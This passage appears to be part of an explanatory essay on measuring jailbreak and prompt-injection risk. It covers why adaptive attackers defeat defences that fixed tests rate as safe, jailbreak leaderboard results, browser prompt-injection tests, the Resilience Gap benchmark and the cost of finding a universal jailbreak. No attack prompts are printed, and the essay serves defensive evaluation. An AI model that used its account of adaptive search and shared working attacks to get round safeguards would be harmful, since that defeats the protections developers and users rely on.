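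Unequal difficulty can only slow the rise in success rate over repeated attempts, but an attacker who works out from each refusal what to change will do better than the formula predicts. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit. A forecaster needs success rates measured at several numbers of attempts, and these are scarce. In VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison of four developers, only Anthropic published them.

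### Attackers search for failures

A test draws prompts from a fixed set, but an attacker in deployment searches for failures, choosing each prompt after seeing how the defence responded to the last. Reweighting the test cannot correct for this, because the mix of prompts in deployment depends on where the model fails.

Suppose there are 1,000 known styles of attack. An old model is vulnerable to 100 of them, and a new model to only one. On a test that tries every style once, the success rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. If attackers find the one style that still works and share it, they succeed as often as they did against the old model, and the hundredfold gain disappears. An attacker trying styles in random order would need about 500 attempts on average to find it, instead of 10 with the old model, but everyone they share it with can skip the search.

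In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

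These figures do not forecast failure rates among ordinary users. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with ample computing power and asked whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The figures do show that a low success rate for old attacks provides almost no evidence about new ones. Even when attackers don't adapt, a change of style can defeat a filter, as the guardrail classifiers' results on new prompts suggested.

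### Defences that held up in 2026

Some recent defences have done much better. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations put together by experts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subject areas.

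| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The rule of three puts the share of random combinations that work on the last two models below 0.3%. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the 1,000 tested were a simple random sample, up to 300,000 could work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a particular model.

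The two weaker models, Grok and Gemini, differed less against expert attackers. Random combinations succeeded 3.5 times as often against Grok as against Gemini, but expert combinations succeeded only 1.7 times as often, so Gemini's advantage shrank by more than half on a log scale.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, which puts the success rate for similar scenarios below 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Earlier in the year, Dziemian (2026) reported on a public contest run by the same firm, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and at least one attack succeeded against each.

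The rule of three applies only to attacks like the ones already tried. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison discussed a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate of such attempts, but Willison (2026) warned that there is no guarantee a more sophisticated attack would also fail.

### Scores with and without attack

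A benchmark can measure the effect of attacks directly by giving a model the same harmful requests in plain form and in disguise. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* with 264 requests and eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap.

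The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which, given the overall average, implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five were safer under attack than without it. They may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks. The automated grader may also have made errors.

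A gap near zero is weak evidence of safety in use, because the benchmark uses only known, single-message attacks that do not adapt to the model. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would have had a small gap on a test like this. A large gap is more informative, since it shows that even attackers who copy old techniques will get through.

### When past attacks can support a forecast

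Forecasts from past attacks are most reliable when the attackers are numerous, unsophisticated and slow to change. Suppose 10,000 users a week paste in old jailbreaks from internet forums, and 1% succeed. If the model, the product and the jailbreaks stay the same, about 100 successes is a reasonable forecast for next week. The developer can test this method by checking how well it would have predicted earlier weeks.

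A single discovery can break this pattern. If someone publishes a prompt that works half the time and a tenth of the users adopt it, successes jump from 100 to 590 in a week. No one could have predicted the jump from the earlier data. Replayed conversations have the same weakness, because they contain only attacks that people tried on the old model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecast during deployment, using the riskiest queries seen so far. This would at least shorten the delay before a developer notices the jump.

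Past attacks can also help predict where a model is weak, even when they can't predict how often it will fail. Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of random and expert attacks on Grok and Gemini, across ten combinations of model and subject. A developer could use low-effort random attacks to decide which subjects need better defences first. But this evidence comes only from models with many known weaknesses, and both kinds of attack used the same pool of techniques.

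For determined attackers, the cost of a successful attack is easier to estimate than its frequency. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that resisted this search, they could calculate only a minimum cost, and a better method of attack could lower that minimum.
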